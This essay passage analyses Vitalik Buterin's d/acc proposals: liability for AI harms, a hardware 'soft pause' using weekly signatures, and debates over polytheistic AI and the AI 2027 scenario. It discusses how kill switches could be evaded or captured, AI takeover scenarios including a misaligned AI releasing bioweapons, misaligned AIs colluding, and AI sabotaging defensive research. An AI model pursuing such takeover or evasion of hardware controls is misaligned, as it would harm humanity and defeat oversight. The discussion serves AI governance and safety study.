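Buterin thought the most compelling criticism of his first d/acc essay came from people who work on AI safety. They agreed that societies could build all the defences on his list if they had half a century to prepare. But they thought AGI was likely to arrive in about three years, and superintelligence about three years after that. They argued that people would therefore have to slow down the dangerous technology as well as speed up the good, which would mean passing strong regulations that powerful people would resent. Buterin admitted that his essay had offered little on this beyond vague appeals not to build risky kinds of superintelligence.

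In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) replied to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which companies build superhuman AI by 2027. He wrote that his own timelines were longer and that his arguments for defence grew stronger as timelines lengthened. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on LessWrong, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed with the second point. In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that people build defences early even when they can. He asked why nobody had made an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

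In January 2025, Buterin considered what regulation he would support in "the least convenient world", where the risk is high and superintelligence may be five years away. He suggested legal liability for the harm AI causes and, in case that is too weak, a way to switch off most of the world's AI hardware for a year or two.

### Who should pay for the damage?

Under a liability rule, people harmed by an AI can sue whoever is responsible. Buterin likes this because, unlike SB 1047's threshold, it does not depend on a guess about what dangerous models will cost to train. A developer who spent $6 million training a harmful model would owe as much for the same harm as one who spent $6 billion.

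Buterin would place liability on users first, because they decide what an AI does. People liable for an AI's mistakes would want one that kept checking what they intended. He compares such systems to "mecha suits for the human mind" and contrasts them with AI that acts on its own like a new form of life, which he thinks is the kind most likely to go rogue. User liability also has fewer side effects than company liability. A company liable for everything its customers do has reason to keep its models closed, demand identity documents and refuse service to whole regions.

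Holding users liable is difficult because many have little money and some are anonymous. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI company could pay damages, so companies would still compete to sell products that were unlikely to get customers sued. He accepts that this is only a partial answer, so he would also consider liability for developers and for deployers, who offer AI as a service. Both usually have more money than users and can make a model safer before it reaches them.

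Open-weight models are a gap in this plan, because users can run them without a deployer and retrain them to remove the developer's safeguards. Buterin expects the most powerful models to be closed anyway. He compares liability for deployers and developers to a tax on control, under which people may build things they do not control but must use some of any control they keep, say 20%, for society's purposes. Taken literally, this would reward a developer for publishing a dangerous model's weights, since giving up control would also reduce its obligation to society.

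Buterin proposes making the owners of hacked equipment liable. If an AI broke into a laboratory's machines and used them to make a virus, the laboratory would have to pay part of the damages. Owners of computers and biological equipment everywhere would then have a reason to secure them in advance, which is what d/acc supporters want. Buterin sees a similar use of liability in Taiwan's experiments against false advertising.

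But this rule would hold the victim of a break-in liable. A small clinic cannot judge whether its software would withstand a superintelligence, so it might move everything to a large cloud company that could afford better security, which would add to the concentration of power that d/acc opposes. Courts could limit the problem by holding owners liable only when they neglected reasonable precautions. Buterin himself warns against putting liability everywhere, because small innovators benefit when they don't have to fear lawsuits.

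Even a rich defendant may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer worth $50 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected payment is $50 million, or 0.5% of the expected damage. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents, so that a developer would pay for the risk of a larger disaster while it still had the money. This works only if a smaller accident comes first, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

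Buterin concedes that armed forces would mostly escape liability. In the United States, people can generally sue the federal government only where Congress has allowed it, and Congress has not allowed suits over wartime combat. Suing a foreign army would be even harder, and the victims of a secret project might never learn what had harmed them.

### How the soft pause would work

Buterin says he would support the soft pause if he were convinced that the world needed something more "muscular" than liability. The pause is meant to allow a 90 to 99% cut in the world's available computing power for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. That ratio is a guess, and Covid vaccines suggest a smaller one, since developers produced them in under a year when a new vaccine had usually taken about ten.

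A simple version would require owners to register their AI hardware and prove where it is, so that governments could order them to turn it off. Buterin's more advanced version would build the off-switch into the hardware:

1. Manufacturers add a small trusted chip to all industrial-scale AI hardware. The chip can recognize the digital signatures of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties.
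2. Every week, each body issues a signature that approves one more week of operation. Anyone can check a signature, but only the body with the secret key can produce it.
3. The trusted chip checks for all three signatures and lets the hardware keep running.
4. If any signature is missing, the hardware stops when the week runs out.

Before a crisis, developers would notice little except the need to go online once a week. Buterin counts that annoyance as an advantage because it would make people resist extending the scheme to home computers. Laptops and other consumer devices would not have the chip, which is one reason he aims for 90 to 99% rather than 100%.

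Buterin has kept to this idea. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres in December 2025, Buterin replied that people should build an emergency "pause button" instead of slowing AI immediately, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*. A year later, EconoTimes listed cryptographic checks among the safeguards he wanted.

### Why exemptions would be hard

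The weekly signatures would cover a period of time, not a particular machine, so the same three would work on every machine in the world. If the international bodies gave them to one army during a pause, anyone who obtained a copy could restart any other machine. The bodies might still try to share the signatures secretly. Buterin suggests that the trusted chip could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, where everybody could use them. Such a proof is cryptographic evidence that reveals nothing beyond the fact it proves.

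A legal shutdown order lacks this protection, because officials can exempt a data centre by adding a sentence. Many hardware proposals lack it too. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that would slow hardware down under conditions that regulators or developers set in advance. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticizes full kill switches as too drastic, since they would also halt harmless work on the same system, and proposes finer control. Engineers have good reason to prefer finer control, but an official who can slow down selected work can also slow down a rival's company or spare a favourite. D/acc supporters therefore value Buterin's switch because it cannot be applied selectively.

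Because the switch is so blunt, a pause would stop medical research and weather forecasting on locked hardware along with any dangerous training run. The international bodies would therefore be reluctant to start one on ambiguous evidence, which may be the only kind available before a catastrophe.

The protection against exemptions also covers only hardware that contains the lock. An army could order chips without the lock or keep using old ones. If a pause stopped 98% of industrial AI computing and one army owned the other 2%, that army would have a monopoly for as long as the pause lasted. Buterin wrote in July 2025 that "military-adjacent actors" must not be allowed to exempt themselves from a hardware treaty. Under his design, they would have to seek exemptions at the factory rather than through the weekly signatures, and inspectors have a better chance of noticing an exemption there.

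### Why the pause could only be temporary

Buterin calls both liability and the hardware pause flawed stopgaps. He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. Pausing only industrial-scale hardware would then not stop people from running dangerous AI on laptops.

Buterin's estimate of five years looks too short for training a frontier model on a laptop. Scott Alexander, defending controls on AI chips in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, says the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. At that rate, a cluster that costs $8 billion today would still cost about $1.3 billion in five years. Better algorithms would have to make up nearly all of the difference between that and the price of a laptop. The estimate is more plausible for running a model that somebody else has trained,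 because Alexander says the price of using AI falls by 98% a year.

Better algorithms would also weaken a hardware pause over time. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, developers could make up for a tenfold cut in computing power in about two years and a hundredfold cut in about four. The real delay would probably be longer, since researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. Still, the estimate fits Buterin's plan for one or two years of work on defences. He notes that hardware built to resist hackers would also help inspectors verify a treaty.

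### Is this centralization under another name?

Buterin objects to giving a few institutions extreme power over AI, but his own proposal would let three institutions stop most of the world's AI, which is central control in any ordinary sense. His best defence is that these institutions would own no models or data centres, and could stop AI but not build or use it. Even if all three became corrupt, they could not use their signatures to run a robot army, watch a population or choose which companies survived. The founders of MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI would also hold kill switches, but they would own the project, and it would be the only one with AGI.

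A government that captured one of the three bodies could start a pause by withholding that body's signature, but it would have to control all three to prevent a pause. That bias toward pausing is reasonable in a safety device, but it would let one captured body threaten to halt every business that relied on AI. The threat would be worst from a government with its own unlocked chips, because it could stop everyone else's machines and keep running its own. The claim that nobody could use the switch to gain a monopoly therefore holds only if no large stock of hardware exists outside the system.

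Coercion is another risk, since a government could arrest officials in its country who held the secret keys, or seize the keys. A thief with one body's key could sign in its place and cancel its veto, but the other two bodies could still stop the machines. This protection would be weak if the same few governments funded and staffed all three bodies.

A body might also fail to sign without anyone intending a pause. If each body had a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing any given week because of a cyberattack or a political quarrel, and the failures were independent, the world's industrial AI would have about a 14% chance of stopping by accident each year. If any two signatures were enough, the yearly chance would fall to about one in 6,400, but no body could start a pause alone. A grace period would also prevent accidents, but it would let a dangerous system run for longer. Even without a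 grace period, machines could keep running for up to a week after a body decided to stop them.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed Plan A, a longer slowdown with different people in control of the switch. It would delay superintelligence to 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Alexander explains that the chips would eventually let either the United States or China halt work in the data centres at any time. Those two governments could enforce an agreement much better than three international bodies could. But they also have two of the world's strongest armed forces, and every other country would depend on their restraint. Unlike Buterin's proposal, Plan A would also ban training new open-weight models.

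Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says that international control of AGI would create a "hegemon" only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. A commenter replied that the Council's permanent members would veto any binding AGI treaty. A Security Council veto blocks a new action, but a veto over the weekly signatures in Buterin's proposal would shut down machines that people were using. Countries would have more to fear from it, and whoever held it could demand more in return for signing.

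Alexander has a good answer to critics who call chip controls like Plan A's a surveillance state. The United States already requires factories and pharmacies that handle drugs such as Xanax to register and accept inspections, and most people hardly notice. Ordinary devices could stay outside the rules because, by Plan A's estimate, training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, far too many to link together in secret. This defence works for Buterin's proposal too, but it only addresses citizens' privacy. Unlike pharmacy registration, the soft pause could also let one country shut down another's industry.

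The charge of centralization is therefore fair, but a captured pause switch would do less lasting harm than a captured superintelligence. People under an unjustified pause could remove the locks or make chips without them, and they would still have every technology that does not depend on AI. By contrast, a government with the only superintelligence might leave its people no way to escape its control. But the workarounds for an unjustified pause would also let a country break a justified one.

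### Would anyone enforce it?

Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported an exchange in which a critic called the soft pause naive and argued that nobody could cut the world's computing power so far without military enforcement, which was not going to happen. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but said that almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI was difficult. He thought his was easier than other pauses because governments would make the crucial decision before the dangerous period began, and a country that later wanted to defect would have to make new hardware, which would take months of preparation.

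This is a reasonable answer to the fear of sudden, secret cheating, and the chip industry's structure supports it. In 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide made advanced chips. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, 2026), which explains how a pause could work, also points to severe bottlenecks in the supply of AI chips. In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, Krueger (2026), who wants to stop AI altogether, also argues for targeting the chips.

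Buterin's reply does not explain why governments would join, or what would happen to one that openly refused. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty limiting AI development, acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer. If a large country rejected the treaty, the others would have to rely on sanctions or force, as the critic said.

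A soft pause might be easier to verify than other AI treaties. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that inspectors can tell uranium enriched for power stations from uranium enriched for bombs, but that forbidden computations leave no physical traces in a data centre. But during a soft pause, nearly all industrial AI computing would be forbidden, so inspectors would mainly have to check whether the machines were on. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Inspectors would have a harder job before the pause, when they had to confirm that the chips in every country, including those in military buildings, contained working locks.

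### Can engineers build the lock in time?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of controlling AI through hardware by how close each is to working. The methods for monitoring data centres are mostly ready, but those that would stop the machines are not.

| What a soft pause would need | Ansari's rating | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of data centres | Deployable now | They take many people and are not continuous |
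| Detection of large sites by power use | Deployable now, roughly | It cannot tell AI from other heavy computing |
| Checks on where chips are | Near-term | Someone might fake locations on a large scale |
| Off-switches inside chips | Needs research and development | New hardware takes years to design and make |
| Joint approval by several parties | Speculative | No prototype exists |

The joint approval that Ansari assessed would control individual training runs, but as with Buterin's weekly signatures, nobody has worked out who would choose the signatories, how they would manage their keys, or what a machine should do when a signatory does not respond. Ansari also thinks many states would reject a power to switch off hardware remotely if one authority held it. Researchers have suggested sharing that power among several countries but have not designed the arrangement in detail.

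The most detailed off-switch design Ansari describes would scatter thousands of tiny security blocks across a chip. Each would need regular permission to keep part of the chip's essential circuitry working. A block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use only 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100 chip. An attacker would have to defeat a great many blocks, but all of them would be physically exposed. Another design puts one guard processor in a sealed case that can permanently disable the chip if anyone opens it. A single processor is easier to protect, but an attacker would need to defeat only that one.

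A government with months of access to a chip might defeat either design. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, a widely used system for protecting sensitive computations on ordinary processors. Ansari therefore recommends a more modest standard, under which tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, as in nuclear safeguards. That could be enough for the soft pause if inspectors had access and other governments acted on their findings.

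Time is a bigger difficulty. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop controls of this kind, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Buterin wrote in November 2026 that some people think a superintelligence able to destroy the world may be less than three years away. If they are right, the soft pause would come too late, as would the slow defensive technologies it was supposed to protect.

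Old chips cause part of the delay. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that chips without locks will keep working for years but will make up a shrinking share of the total as new ones arrive. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had a lock, a 90% cut in computing power would become possible after a little more than three years and a 99% cut after almost seven. Building data centres faster would make locked chips the majority sooner, but only if the locks are ready before most of the building happens.

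Ramiah and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which proposed a "Compute Pause Button" and called the architecture for a global pause "within reach". Ansari lists their plan among several that depend on technology nobody has yet built to the necessary standard. Cruder methods could be ready sooner, and Alexander accepts that Plan A might have to begin with simpler kill switches. Governments could require data centres to register and then order power companies to cut them off. But officials could leave the power on at a military site, so the pause that could be ready soonest would also have the weakest protection against exemptions.

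Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the US government speed up the work through a defence contract with Nvidia, and use its emergency powers to make the company give it priority. This might save a few years, but the Pentagon would then be helping to design a lock that is supposed to restrict it, and other countries would have good reason to look for a backdoor.

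## Can a world with many powerful AIs stay safe?

If nobody builds the locks in time and governments never agree on a monopoly, several companies and countries will keep building more powerful AI. Supporters of centralization expect one of two bad outcomes. One developer might pull so far ahead that it becomes a monopolist anyway, without the voting rules or inspections of a planned project. Or the developers might stay level, and so many people would have powerful AI that somebody would use it to kill on a huge scale.

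To answer both fears, d/acc supporters have to show that leads will stay small and that defence can keep up with attack. Buterin is fairly hopeful about defence but much less sure that leads will stay small.

### Polytheistic AI

Buterin uses the term "polytheistic AI" for a world with many AIs and developers, none much stronger than the rest. He described it to 80,000 Hours as a world with an AI for every country, and perhaps for every company and person too, where nobody could take over because everyone else would have the means to resist. He said that any political theory based on history before superintelligence would prefer this to building one "big centralised god" and hoping for the best. Millidge (2026) draws the same contrast in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, but claims only a "stable-ish equilibrium" among the many AIs and calls his whole discussion highly speculative.

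In a passage of his 2023 essay that Nielsen quotes, Buterin presents polytheistic AI as the main alternative to a single global organization, but worries that it is "an inherently unstable equilibrium." His two reasons are what happened in Ethereum and the possibility that AI will learn to improve itself.

### How Ethereum loosened the grip of one program

The people who keep Ethereum running, called validators, put up a deposit and vote on which transactions are valid. They each run one of several independently written programs, known as clients. If most of them choose the same client, one bug can cause errors across most of the network at once. According to *Diversity*, a chapter of an online technical guide to Ethereum, the network is most robust when no more than a third of validators use the same client. Votes become final only when two-thirds of the deposits back them, so if a client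 with less than a third fails completely, the others can carry on.

Ethereum was once far from this, with more than 70% of validators using one client, Prysm. According to Coinlive, Buterin credits the fall in Prysm's share to below 45% to deliberate, coordinated effort rather than any automatic market process. That met the community's goal of keeping every client below half, but it was still well above a third. In *Ethereum in 30 minutes*, Buterin describes a similar change in another layer of the software, where about five years earlier nearly everyone had depended on a client called Geth.

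Ethereum's success is encouraging, but the conditions were unusually good. The clients were free and did much the same job, so validators could switch easily. Everybody could estimate each client's share and stood to lose money if the network failed. A company with the best AI would give up revenue and influence by letting others catch up, and its customers have little reason to pay for the second-best model to preserve a balance of power.

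It can also be hard to tell how many independent actors there are. Lido, a service that pools people's deposits, held a little under 30% of the total when Buterin gave his talk. Lido divides its deposits among about 40 operators, and he thought it reasonable to count it as between one and 40 actors. He sees the same problem in AI. In *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, Buterin (2026) says the world has at most about twenty big models, which "really are more like three," because developers use the same data and train open models on the outputs of earlier ones. Like the five projects that shared a flaw, twenty similar models may give little more protection than one.

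### How a small lead could become a large one

Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every AI improves exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a developer that is slightly ahead gets further ahead.

An invented example shows how. Suppose AI systems do the research that improves them, so that an AI's percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its ability, *x*. With time *t* in years and suitable units, d*x*/d*t* = *x*², which gives

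*x*(*t*) = 1 / (1/*x*₀ − *t*),

where *x*₀ is the ability it starts with. Let the leader start at 1.1 and the follower at 1.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | 2.4 | 2 | 1.2 times |
| 0.8 years | 9.2 | 5 | 1.8 times |
| 0.9 years | 110 | 10 | 11 times |

The follower reaches every level of ability about 33 days after the leader, yet the leader's advantage grows from 10% to elevenfold. A lead measured in months can therefore look harmless until growth speeds up. The formula soon gives infinite ability, which is impossible, so real growth would have to slow at some point. The balance of power would depend on how soon that happened.

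Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies a developer's computing power by a hundred. The developer could then use that advantage to find the next improvements before anyone else. When Ethereum became unbalanced, people noticed and corrected it, but he fears that once AIs are stronger than people there will be "no force that can push things back into balance." Nielsen thought this was likely because information industries tend to have one dominant winner.

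Millidge thinks a world of many AIs is more likely because extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns, developers can't add hardware without limit, and the leading competitors are close together. All three were broadly true of AI in the early 2020s, but an AI that could do its own research might change the returns to intelligence and the gap between competitors.

### AI 2027 and Buterin's reply

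In the *AI 2027* scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates AI research and leaves its rivals behind. In one ending, the United States slows down long enough to make its AI's reasoning understandable. In the other, it races China, both countries' AIs are misaligned, and the two systems agree on a joint successor called Consensus-1. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 infects nearly everyone with a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons, activates them with a chemical spray, and uses drones to kill the survivors.

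Kokotajlo reposted Buterin's July 2025 reply on LessWrong and commented on it almost line by line. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. Even in the ending where everyone dies, doctors can cure cancer and ageing by 2029, and Buterin argues that a world with such medicine would also be much harder to poison. He doesn't dispute the scenario's dates or ask whether superintelligence is dangerous by default.

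He estimates, for example, that cleaner indoor air might cut transmission of airborne disease fourfold. Rapid tests might cut it threefold if infected people learned at once that they should stay home, and a general boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission by a factor of 18. Someone with measles infects perhaps 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so this would be about enough to stop measles from spreading. The three figures are rough guesses, though, and they multiply only if none of the measures makes another less effective.

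Buterin doesn't expect people to win such a war cleanly. He hopes that a high chance of partial failure would deter an AI already in a comfortable position from attacking. Deterrence might only delay an attack by a patient AI, but the delay would give people more time to find out what it was planning.

For these defences to work, he says, three further things must be true:

- Local authorities run physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control them all.
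- Consensus-1 cannot hack every country's or city's defences at once.
- Consensus-1 has not persuaded people that they don't need to defend themselves.

He thinks governments might all buy their physical security systems from one contractor, or they might combine local and open-source technology. Kokotajlo answers that even well-protected places could lose a war. France could have a power grid that no superintelligence could hack and still be unable to beat a robot army built jointly by the United States and China.

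Buterin admits that he is more optimistic about stopping hacking than most security experts. He expects software makers to run AI bug finders on their code before release, until almost nothing exploitable is left in the parts that matter most. His evidence is weak, a chart of falling bug rates that he got from an AI research tool. His better argument is that if 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed could not write secure code, superintelligence would be much weaker than *AI 2027* assumes. This shows that secure code should be possible in such a world, but not that the superintelligence would write it for the people it planned to attack.

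He wants everyone to have their own local AI, loyal to them, to help them resist persuasion. An early example is a Taiwanese app that runs on the user's phone and checks messages for scams and rumours. He doubts that everyone would adopt such tools in time, so he would begin with politicians, civil servants and programmers at key companies. Each would have an AI analyst only slightly less capable than the AI trying to persuade them. Kokotajlo asked where the analyst would come from. In *AI 2027*, no other company has an AI that is both nearly as capable as OpenBrain's and trustworthy. China's comes closest, but it is misaligned too, and American leaders wouldn't trust it anyway.

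### Would the defenders have comparable AI?

All three conditions depend on the defenders having good AI, and Kokotajlo and Buterin disagree less about this than they first appear to. Kokotajlo agrees that a rival with a friendly AI could prepare for any particular attack and foil it. But he expects no such rival to exist by then, because OpenBrain would have bought its competitors, merged with them or driven them out of business. Buterin concedes that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets far ahead.

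Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson, the Forethought researcher, disagree about how far defenders can fall behind the frontier. Kokotajlo fears that defenders six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier even while AI was rapidly improving itself, but he thinks that making an AI trustworthy would delay a careful company by more than three months. Davidson thinks a six-month delay would be fine, because an AI trying to take over has to build factories and robots, which takes years. He also sees Buterin's argument as a reason to oppose a single AGI project, because if only one laboratory solves alignment, its AI can still protect everyone unless a merger has already closed that laboratory.

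Factories take longer to build than software, which supports Davidson's argument. The example above supports Kokotajlo's, because six months could mean an enormous difference in planning and persuasion.

If Amodei's estimate of the leads is right, the American companies may be close enough to check one another by Kokotajlo's standard, while the Chinese ones are not. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are also some months behind the best closed ones available to the public, and the true gap is larger because the leading companies have stronger models they haven't released.

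The gap between open-weight and closed models matters a great deal to d/acc. A city or hospital that relied on a closed model would depend on the company running it, and might need protection from that same company. Buterin therefore thinks opposing open models becomes riskier, and Kokotajlo agrees. But Buterin doesn't conclude that publishing the results would justify speeding up frontier AI. Another commenter pointed out that hobbyists already strip the safeguards from open models, so a smaller gap would help attackers too.

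Close competitors would be little help if all their AIs were misaligned. Abram Demski, an AI alignment theorist, objected that in *AI 2027* every new defence would come from AIs in a single coalition, which could fail to produce the defence that mattered or produce a poor version of it. He added that even hundreds of AI companies might not be enough, since they would train their systems with similar methods and data. Davidson suggested having human experts and the AI each list the fifty most promising defensive projects. If the AI missed a good idea that the humans found, its developers would have some evidence of sabotage and could train against it. Kokotajlo expects such suspicion to change nothing. He said outsiders can already list reforms that OpenAI ought to make and hasn't, and few people treat the list as proof of bad intentions.

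Lukas Finnveden, another Forethought researcher, worried that several misaligned superintelligences would cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't betray the others to the humans for a reward. People could offer it a contract that courts would enforce, while AIs planning a coup would have only each other's promises to rely on. Finnveden favours offering such deals but doubts that they would reliably prevent a takeover, and another commenter thought people could never check whether a superintelligence intended to keep its side of a deal. The exchange suggests that, however many AIs there are, polytheistic AI is safe only if at least one of the strongest is on people's side and people can tell which one.

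Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story in a few pages, from the defences people start building today to the point where those defences stop a takeover. He predicted that Buterin would keep finding defences that nobody could build in time. The challenge is fair, but a story in which every step goes wrong for the defenders isn't evidence. Kokotajlo admits that real events would probably be messier than *AI 2027*. He doesn't want a single AI hegemon himself. Luisa Rodriguez reports in a summary of an interview with him that he favours international agreements backed by hardware checks, with democratic processes to choose the AIs' values. He gives humanity a 25 to 30% chance of achieving this.

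### Who finds the bugs first?

Buterin is hopeful about software security because defenders see their code before they publish it. He told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that when attackers and defenders have the same bug finder, defenders can therefore use it first. Secure software would rule out every AI takeover scenario that depends on hacking. He doesn't expect all bugs to disappear, because some arise from intentions that are complicated and hard to put into code. Where security isn't critical, he thinks companies will use cheaper programming to write more code instead of safer code. He also wants chips that people can verify, since a secure program is little use on a compromised machine.

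Defenders lose their head start with code that is already in use. Attackers can search it for flaws at the same time as its developers, and even after the developers release a fix, every website that hasn't installed it remains exposed.

The argument also assumes that attackers and defenders have equally good tools. If the attackers' AI were six months ahead, it might find flaws that the defenders' AI had missed, which is the situation Kokotajlo fears. Defenders therefore need early access to the best models, and a government or company with a monopoly could grant or refuse it. Individual cases would reveal little about which side was winning, because attackers who find a flaw first have good reason to keep it secret, so the public hears more about the flaws that defenders find.

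### Why biology may be different

Rob Wiblin suggested to Buterin that contests between machines may favour defence, because a machine that can find a weakness can usually repair it, while contests between machines and people may favour attack. Nobody can update a human body the way programmers can send a finished software fix around the world in minutes. Wiblin called people a "legacy piece of technology" and said that even a vaccine only helps an immune system that evolution produced.

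Buterin proposed using technology to shield people from danger. Some cryptocurrency wallets already show users what a payment will do before they approve it, and warn them if they are dealing with a stranger. Air filters and ultraviolet lamps could similarly protect people from disease, with the major advantage that they work against germs nobody has identified. He described a plague that kills 45% of those it infects and spreads from each person to 18 others. Filtering alone might halve the number of people each person infects, and wastewater monitoring could detect the outbreak before it reached every big city.

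He also admitted that the balance could shift suddenly in either direction. Monitors that already detect Covid would easily detect a slightly altered version but might miss a wholly new pathogen, and nobody knows how to defend against weapons built with advanced nanotechnology. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter imagined a superintelligence designing a virus that could get through one kind of filter and then selling everyone that filter.

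Slow adoption may be a bigger obstacle than clever attackers. Buterin complained in 2024 that governments still weren't putting in place many basic pandemic protections that needed no compulsion and at most $5 billion of government money. A website owner can install a patch in an afternoon, but fitting air filters in the world's schools, offices and trains would take years even with plenty of money, and an attacker needs only one pathogen that works before then.

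Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for his work on cryptography, objected more generally that AI will probably speed up research in every field at once, and that a single technology that strongly favours attack might be enough to cause extinction. When Wiblin put this to Buterin, he replied that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Cannons broke castle walls, but war as a whole isn't clearly easier for attackers now than it was a thousand years ago. Buterin is more worried about the transition, when old defences stop working before new ones are ready. The cannon example is also less reassuring if a new weapon could kill everyone the first time someone used it.

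Nielsen calls such weapons "recipes for ruin", technologies that could wreck civilization and that almost anyone could make if they knew how. D/acc seems sensible to him if no such recipes exist. If they do, he considers it a good start that leaves out the main problem, which is how to keep people from discovering them. Kokotajlo notes that societies prevent murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour wouldn't be practical. People who could design a plague at home might likewise need some policing, however good the filters were.

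### Verdon's answer

Guillaume Verdon, the leading advocate of e/acc, argues that if powerful AI reaches enough people, no government or company can use it to dominate the rest. In April 2026, he and Buterin debated whether anyone can or should steer AI progress, and how open source and decentralization affect who benefits, according to a16z. Naam argues similarly in *Two AI futures to choose from* for a "Plural" world, in which billions of people with access to powerful AI check one another.

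Spreading capability has a practical advantage over d/acc, because nobody has to decide which technologies count as defensive, and it directly addresses Buterin's worry about monopoly. But giving everyone the same AI makes people equally safe only where defence is at least as easy as attack. That may be true of software, where a website's owner and a hacker can run the same bug finder. With plagues, if everyone could make one and one person in a million would, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world, and everyone else would still need filters and vaccines, however good their intentions. Buterin therefore wants to spread defensive technologies first and be more selective about spreading others.

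The two also differ over speed. If AI improves itself faster and faster, accelerating everything could turn a lead of a few weeks into a decisive one before the technology spreads. Verdon's approach works best if progress stays gradual enough for everyone to keep up, and polytheistic AI needs this too.

### AI that extends human thought

Even a stable balance among superintelligences might leave people with nothing to decide. Buterin's longer-term proposal is to make people part of the superintelligence, starting with ordinary tools. In his 2026 talk, he asks for AI that is a "bicycle for the mind" and not a car in which the user falls asleep. Such an AI would let users correct it while it worked and would have limits on what it could do alone. If a website tricked an assistant told to buy coffee, for example, the assistant still couldn't empty its owner's account. It would ask its owner,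 or an independent model, to confirm risky actions.

He expects these tools to develop gradually into eye tracking, then brain-computer interfaces, and perhaps eventually uploaded minds. In a passage of his 2023 essay that Nielsen quotes, he argues that this could be safer than building independent AI. If people give feedback at every step, they have less reason to hand high-level planning to a machine, and the machine has fewer chances to do something nobody wanted. This approach would also give ambitious engineers something to build, whereas many safety campaigners only tell them to stop.

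Nielsen is more pessimistic, because technology tends to give control to the people who make it. His web browser is open source, so in principle he could change it, but in practice he uses what he is given. A brain implant could make that dependence much worse. Buterin shares the concern and wants security-minded open-source developers to lead the field, though few patients could inspect their own implant's code.

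Competition is a further difficulty. Wiblin compared a human-AI hybrid to an aeroplane built around a live bird, which would be slower than an ordinary aeroplane. If an AI thinks faster without a person attached, companies and armies that drop the person will win. Buterin answered that intelligence is harder to specify than flight, that people evolved to handle complicated social life, and that developers already build AI out of human writing. He conceded that competition might eventually remove these advantages.

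Wiblin's simplest objection was that merging will probably come too late. When they spoke in 2024, he thought dangerous AGI might arrive within five or ten years, well before brain-computer interfaces were good enough, and AI has since advanced faster than Buterin then expected. Buterin doesn't claim the interfaces will be ready. He gives some weight to timelines of five, fifty and even five hundred years and wants people to work on all of them, partly because anyone who delays AI has to say what the extra time is for. On the shortest timeline, his proposal works only if somebody delays AI first, and the chips for his own soft pause are also years away.
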